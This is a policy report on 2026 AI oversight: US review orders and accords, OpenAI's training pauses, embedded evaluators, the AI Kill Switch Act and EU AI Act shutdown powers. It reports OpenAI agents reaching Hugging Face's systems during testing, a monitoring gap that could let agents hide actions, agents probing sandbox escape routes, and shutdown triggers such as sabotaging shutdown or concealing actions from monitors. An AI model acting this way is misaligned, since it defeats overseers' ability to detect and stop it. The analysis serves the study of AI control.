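Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered this. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the pressure came from the government's power over Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that similar orders could follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*,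 quotes the company's warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety.

Principle may have played a smaller part in Anthropic's decision not to sue. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power if a statute set out a fair and transparent process, but said this order did not meet that standard. It could have made the same argument to a judge, so its principles better explain why it obeyed the order.

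## Voluntary government review of new models in the United States

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine new models before release. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, but by the end of the month they had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new model.

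### What the order covers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". On this wording, the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

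A developer may ask officials whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer.

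The order contains no procedure for handling a model that alarms the testers. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut this to 30 days, and that the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach" in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

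Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on such powers when he restricted Anthropic's models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if officials kept a model for 40 days or rejected every partner the developer proposed.

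### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. During this preview, officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

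OpenAI opened the preview that Friday to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

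Altman's objection partly applies to the order itself, which gives officials a role in choosing trusted partners. But the order describes a joint choice, while Altman described officials approving each customer. A bank or security firm chosen for the preview gains a commercial advantage because it can start repairing its software before its competitors. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders could not check who had benefited.

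The request also came before the review process existed. The order had given officials 60 days to design one, and in June they had been working on it for only three weeks. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

### What refusing would have cost

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request to take down its newest models, and within hours it received a legal order that led it to shut them down worldwide. Those models were still offline when OpenAI received its own request. Axios' *Scoop* on the return of Fable 5 reports that the shutdown froze developers' automated work mid-task and that companies rushed to replace Fable with competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer a late launch to a shutdown after release.

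Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay would do OpenAI 10 units of harm and a shutdown after launch would do 50. Refusing to delay would then make sense only if OpenAI thought the chance of a shutdown was below one in five. It might reasonably have thought so before June, but that was much harder to believe after 12 June. The government's legal case for treating use of a hosted model as an export was weak, but OpenAI would have had to fight it in court while its model was offline.

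OpenAI's explanation fits this calculation. The company called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it expected an immediate full launch to run into trouble. But the threat may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had already worked with government testers and shown officials the model and its launch plans. The delay was short, and OpenAI had time to plan a smaller launch, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a model that people were already using.

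OpenAI's public complaints are some evidence that it acted reluctantly. On the day the preview opened, it wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

In October Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, made the threat explicit by vowing to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The review was still voluntary, but a company that declined could expect the government to look for other ways to pressure it.

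### Meta holds out, then helps write the next agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting the government test unreleased models before 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026. That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement, The Straits Times reported in June in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, citing the New York Times. Officials had been pressing Meta by email, and the company replied that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

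Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April without an agreement, and there are no reports that the government punished it for doing so. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* describes Muse Spark as not quite as powerful as other companies' best models. That may explain why Meta faced little consequence for holding out, since an emergency order would have been harder to justify against a weaker model.

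Meta does not seem to have announced that it signed the testing agreement, but it did move closer to the administration. Asianet Newsable's *META, GOOGL Stocks In Focus* cites a Reuters report that officials invited Meta to a meeting about the new review process in August. By the end of September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly drafted the administration's next agreement with the industry.

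### A review process that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the review framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies, but they did not plan to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), which is based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged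 companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

Testing a model close to its release tells testers more about what the public will receive, but by then the developer has probably planned its launch and can less easily make large changes. Earlier testing would also have a better chance of finding risks while the developer is using the model internally.

The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release, even though nobody can reverse their release. The exemption matters less while open models trail closed ones by several months, because a closed model with similar abilities will often have been reviewed first, giving defenders some warning. It would matter a great deal if an open-weight model took the lead.

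### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

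| Company | Government testing of unreleased models | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under way before 2026 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Under way before 2026 | Signed |
| Google | Agreed in May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI | Agreed in May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Agreed in May 2026 | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | No agreement by late June; none announced since | Signed |
| Nvidia | No agreement reported | Signed |
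| Amazon | No agreement reported | Attended, did not sign |

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any faults. Outside auditors then make their own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audit reports and enforces any fixes.

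The accord covers training, so it addresses risks that arise inside a company long before a release, which the June order mostly does not. But each company hires its own auditor, and only the company's own board can require repairs. None of the four layers lets an official or an auditor stop a model.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and was already investigating several AI companies. It might, in principle, bring a case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not. Such a case would punish the misleading claim, so a company could avoid one by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

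The companies agreed to some dates when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. These dates allow outsiders to notice if a company fails to appoint an auditor, but it will be harder to judge how good the auditor is unless someone publishes the reports.

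### Speed against fairness

The case for informal review is strongest when a dangerous ability appears before anyone has written rules for it. Officials settled the GPT-5.6 request in about two weeks, while a law requiring reviews would have to pass Congress and then wait for regulations. Officials could also have extended the preview or added partners as they learned more. The NSA can revise its technical threshold, whereas one fixed by statute might be out of date within a year.

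There is also a reason to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train a model to perform well, or deliberately badly, on a published test, and hostile states would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry American officials most.

Reviewers may get better information if they have no veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an operator has more reason to withhold information when the right holder might use it to overrule the operator. A developer might therefore speak more openly to testers who cannot block its launch. That advantage largely disappears if the developer thinks the testers will take their findings to the Commerce Department.

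Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation object to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than its predecessor's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the public could not check a secret rulebook. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes the group: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

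Secrecy also favours large companies. Three of them commented on the draft, while firms outside the meetings did not know what it contained. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that these firms may not volunteer for review because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. If a smaller developer later had problems, officials could blame it for not cooperating with a process they had never explained to it. No public evidence shows that officials have favoured a particular company in a review, but favouritism would be difficult to detect without published criteria.

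There is also no obvious way to appeal. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, it issued a written order that an affected customer could sue over. A customer that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no order to challenge, because OpenAI had formally made the decision. OpenAI could complain only to the officials whose goodwill it needed for its next launch.

Secrecy is much easier to justify for the NSA's test than for the framework. The executive order requires the government to classify the testing process, but doesn't require it to classify the rules on confidentiality, access and trusted partners. The White House could publish those rules without revealing how it measures a model's hacking skills. Officials had no process in June, so improvisation was easier to defend then than after August, when they had a process and would not publish it.

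### The position in December 2026

By December the United States had a review framework, but it was still voluntary, and no delay or refusal under it had become public. The request over GPT-5.6 came before the framework existed, and the best-known delays since then were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI*. However, a developer could have agreed to postpone a launch after a review without either side having to disclose it.

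The government's ability to carry out such reviews is also in doubt. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called CAISSI, and the extra S stands for "super intelligence". In November *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more money and attention. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

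In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Congress was meanwhile considering a compulsory process. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment, and information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

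The bill would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, which would give officials the formal right they lacked in June. But unlike an ordinary licence requirement, it would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an agency with too few staff to respond in time would lose its chance to object.

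## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and the proposal for a legal shutdown power

An order to stop a model works only if the company running it knows what the model is doing and can halt it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reached the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, while being tested. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

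If an official had ordered OpenAI to stop the responsible agents during that week, the company could not have complied, because it didn't know the agents were its own. It could have obeyed only a much broader order, such as one to halt every run with internet access. A heavier fine for disobedience would have given OpenAI more reason to build good monitoring beforehand, but it wouldn't have helped staff find the right run that week.

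### How quickly OpenAI can notice and stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before July the company monitored mainly the models its staff used internally and its main reinforcement-learning runs. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success.) It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

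The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they don't have to prove that a run is dangerous before stopping it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

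These targets apply only to behaviour that the monitors detect. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

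### What OpenAI paused, and who decided

OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times, and some of the pauses overlapped.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after it discovered its part in the July incident | It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" |
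| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the incident; announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
| Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | Many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | From 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October |
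| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Shelved |

OpenAI presented all of these as its own decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Neither of OpenAI's detailed posts on the summer pauses mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

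No American official had clear legal power to order a pause in training. The White House's review was voluntary, and California's SB 53 does not let regulators halt a model. The Commerce Department could have tried another export-control letter, but that would have restricted foreigners' access to a model and left OpenAI's American staff free to train it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would have had to persuade a court to order a pause. OpenAI's cloud providers may have had a faster way to stop training. Amazon's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk, though OpenAI's own contracts may differ.

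OpenAI also decided when to resume. In September it promised to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

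The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work when it wants to. OpenAI said its security improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it still stopped again in September. But both broad pauses lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons for them, since another incident could have hurt its coming share sale and brought tougher regulation. A long pause that management opposed would be much stronger evidence that someone other than management could enforce one.

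Outsiders also had little way to check whether OpenAI was training. The company restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. Users could see at once that Anthropic had taken Fable offline in June, but a forbidden training run could continue for weeks without the public noticing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders observe the training. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit *embedded evaluators*, independent researchers with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The six companies that signed the White House accord later that month promised only external auditors or evaluators, who would not necessarily have the same access.

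Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI had already admitted in August that its monitoring was incomplete.

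Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR may then tell the public what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio, another evaluator, does narrower reviews of biological risks and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

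Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped it was a first step towards keeping that promise.

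None of these arrangements is known to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares its system to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners report to an authority that can give the bank orders. METR can warn Anthropic's staff and publish its findings, but somebody else has to act on them. Published METR reports could still make existing rights more useful by giving trustees, directors and officials facts that managers might not have volunteered.

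Six people can read only a small part of what a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warned that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They are better placed to find a gap in the monitoring than to catch an agent while it is misbehaving. METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI found such gaps.

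### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

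The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, a new model would not be covered at first, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

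The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

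Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance.

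The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic had no comparable timetable when it negotiated the end of the June order.

In October, Lieu said that people must be able to turn off a system that "goes rogue" or turns out to have unexpected abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His bill would require developers to be able to turn such a model off, but it would not allow the secretary to order a shutdown because of an unexpected ability alone.

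### Would it have applied in July?

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems offered to others. The department could have argued that the test ended when the agents reached another company, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in "a controlled environment". But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good argument that its evaluation was still running.

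Even if the bill had applied, it would have been slow, because it gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so it could have waited until 4 August to report the incident, more than three weeks after the attack began. The bill also doesn't mention training. An order to "shut down such technology" might extend to a training run, but the measures listed in the bill mostly concern models in use.

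### The fine beside the revenue

A company that defied an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other breaches, such as failing to maintain the required shutdown ability, would cost up to $2 million a day. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August and, less certainly, near $70 billion in late September. At those rates, OpenAI would take in about $110 million to $192 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be about 10% to 18% of its daily revenue.

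Whether the fine would deter a company depends on how much it would lose by obeying. Suppose, with invented proportions, that the forbidden model brings in half of the $192 million and yields a profit of $38 million a day. If all the model's customers would leave, the company would make more by paying the fine and continuing to run the model. If it could keep three-quarters of that profit by moving customers to an older model, it would gain only about $10 million a day by disobeying, and the fine would be enough to deter it.

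Besides the fine, the department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and few companies would openly defy a judge. Customers and cloud providers might also abandon a developer that kept running a model the government had declared out of control. Anthropic obeyed the June export-control letter within hours, but that letter threatened both criminal and civil penalties, while the Kill Switch Act contains only civil ones.

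### Objections, and the bill's prospects

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is a weakness that attackers will find. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The comparison is weak for hosted models because companies can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June, and under the bill the developer would operate the switch itself. Officials could inspect the developer's systems to check that it had obeyed an order.

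The objection is stronger for copies on customers' own machines. Anthropic swore in court that it cannot shut down Claude Gov once it has delivered the model to the Pentagon. A rule requiring Anthropic to be able to do so would mean either adding a remote connection to some of the government's most sensitive systems or exempting them. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point said that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

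A sudden shutdown could also harm businesses and public services that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring orders to be proportionate and the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. Foreign governments may be harder to reassure. CyberScoop's article warns that they will hesitate to rely on models that the US government can turn off. The June order had already raised this concern, and a law with published triggers might reduce it a little.

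Politicians and executives disagree about who should decide on a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants the companies to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella has endorsed kill switches under human control, while Bill Gates called them "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring. Gates's point fits the July incident, since OpenAI needed to detect its agents before any switch could help. Lieu tells those who fear for innovation that his bill wouldn't dictate how companies build models or prevent their development. He also opposes a general slowdown.

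On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their chances would then be better in some respects, because Democrats won both houses in November and elected Lieu to their House leadership, and Moran co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump, who said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", could still veto the bill.

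California may act sooner. In November its governor, Gavin Newsom, published a proposal for binding state shutdown orders, described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would have to contain a dangerous model first, and the state would step in if they could not or would not. Unlike the federal bill, the proposal expressly covers training. It would also require developers to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers and have independent experts test the plans regularly. Developers would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if a catastrophe seemed imminent. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law. Models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the proposal.

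## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw AI models

The European Union already has something close to the legal power to shut down AI models that Congress and California are debating. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But most leading developers and much of their compute are outside Europe.

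### From a question to a recall

The rules cover *general-purpose models*, which people can use for many tasks, when a company places them on the European market. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose a "systemic risk", for example by helping with a biological attack or escaping human control. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission has to find a problem and then use its powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act.

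| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, measures to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
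| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules, or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure for evaluations, allows the Commission to ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every kind of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. On paper, this is more access than most outside evaluators get.

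Withdrawing a model ends its supply, while a recall also aims at copies that customers already have. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, though a developer would probably argue that the harshest measures can't require less evidence than the mild ones. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the Commission requests any measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

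The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach. This power may be open to challenge, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures and the regulation is only supposed to settle the details of evaluations and fines. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as grounds for a fine, though the Commission could fine the developer for the underlying breach.

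Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and let the developer's outside lawyers and experts see the file. The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review every other decision the Commission makes under the Act.

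The Commission has separate powers over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Amendments published on EUR-Lex give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most of these products, with the powers of a market regulator, including inspections, periodic penalties and recalls. Their scope is limited for now because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

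### One order, followed through

Suppose an American company sells a model to Europeans through its own website and Amazon's cloud. The AI Office learns that the model has broken into several companies' computers while doing ordinary office tasks, and wants the model off the European market until the American company fixes it.

*Article 54* (RGPD) requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market. The AI Office can write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024). The representative may be an outside firm such as Prighter, whose founder describes this work in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Such a firm can hand over documents but presumably can't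 switch off the model, and the engineers who can are in California.

If the company obeys, it closes the European accounts and asks Amazon to stop selling the model to European customers. This should be easier than obeying the American export-control order of June, which depended on users' nationality and led Anthropic to cut off everyone, including Europeans. A company can use billing addresses and internet connections to estimate where its customers are. Some Europeans would evade the block by making their connections appear to come from another country, but large businesses would have little reason to risk it.

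If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot itself shut off the model. Suppose the company's turnover last year was €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million, and the model earns it €100 million of profit a month in Europe. If the company could keep three-quarters of that profit by moving customers to an older model, obeying would cost it €25 million a month and would take two years to cost as much as the fine, so it should obey. But if every customer would leave, obeying would cost as much as the fine after six months, and a company that expected a longer ban would profit by refusing.

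This assumes that the Commission fines the company only once. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines, and it doesn't specify how often the Commission may fine a company that keeps refusing. The proposed American shutdown law, by contrast, would allow a penalty of up to $20 million for each day of defiance. The European maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's sales. If this company's turnover trebled to €60 billion, the maximum fine would be only 1% of current sales.

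The result also depends on how the model reaches its users.

| How Europeans get the model | If the developer obeys | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted in European data centres | Access ends within hours | The developer risks a fine and has equipment or partners within reach of European courts |
| Hosted only outside Europe | Access ends within hours | The developer risks a fine, but there is no server in Europe to stop |
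| A copy on the customer's premises | The developer stops updates and asks the customer to delete the copy | The customer can continue using it |
| Open weights | The official download ends, but existing copies remain | The download continues too |

A developer with no European data centre still has to follow the Act, because the Act applies to whatever it sells in Europe. But to collect a fine, the Commission would need to find money or property the developer has in Europe, such as payments due from European customers, and a developer that gives its model away may have neither.

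The Commission could try to use an interim measure to stop the release of an open-weight model, but it would have to know about the release in advance and already have evidence of a breach. The developer would also have to hold back the weights everywhere, since Europeans could download a file published in Asia within minutes.

### A legal claim to a data centre, and control of it

Research on the location of compute suggests that Europe can't rely on its own data centres to enforce these orders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the regions (clusters of linked data centres) where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023.

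| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 34 | 27 |
| Regions with AI chips | 11 | 22 |
| Regions with Nvidia's H100, then its best chip | 1 | 8 |

In a census of cloud regions that is now three years old, the EU had more regions than the United States but far fewer with the chips best suited to training large models. The census doesn't count the chips in each region, and it leaves out Google's own chips and private data centres. Europe has probably gained many advanced chips since, though its share of the total may not have changed.

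A foreign company may control even a data centre located in Europe. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment, a rough measure of computing capacity. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56%. The figures end in 2024 and cover all countries outside the United States, not only those in Europe. Projects with no known operator account for another 36% of the investment, so the American share could be higher.

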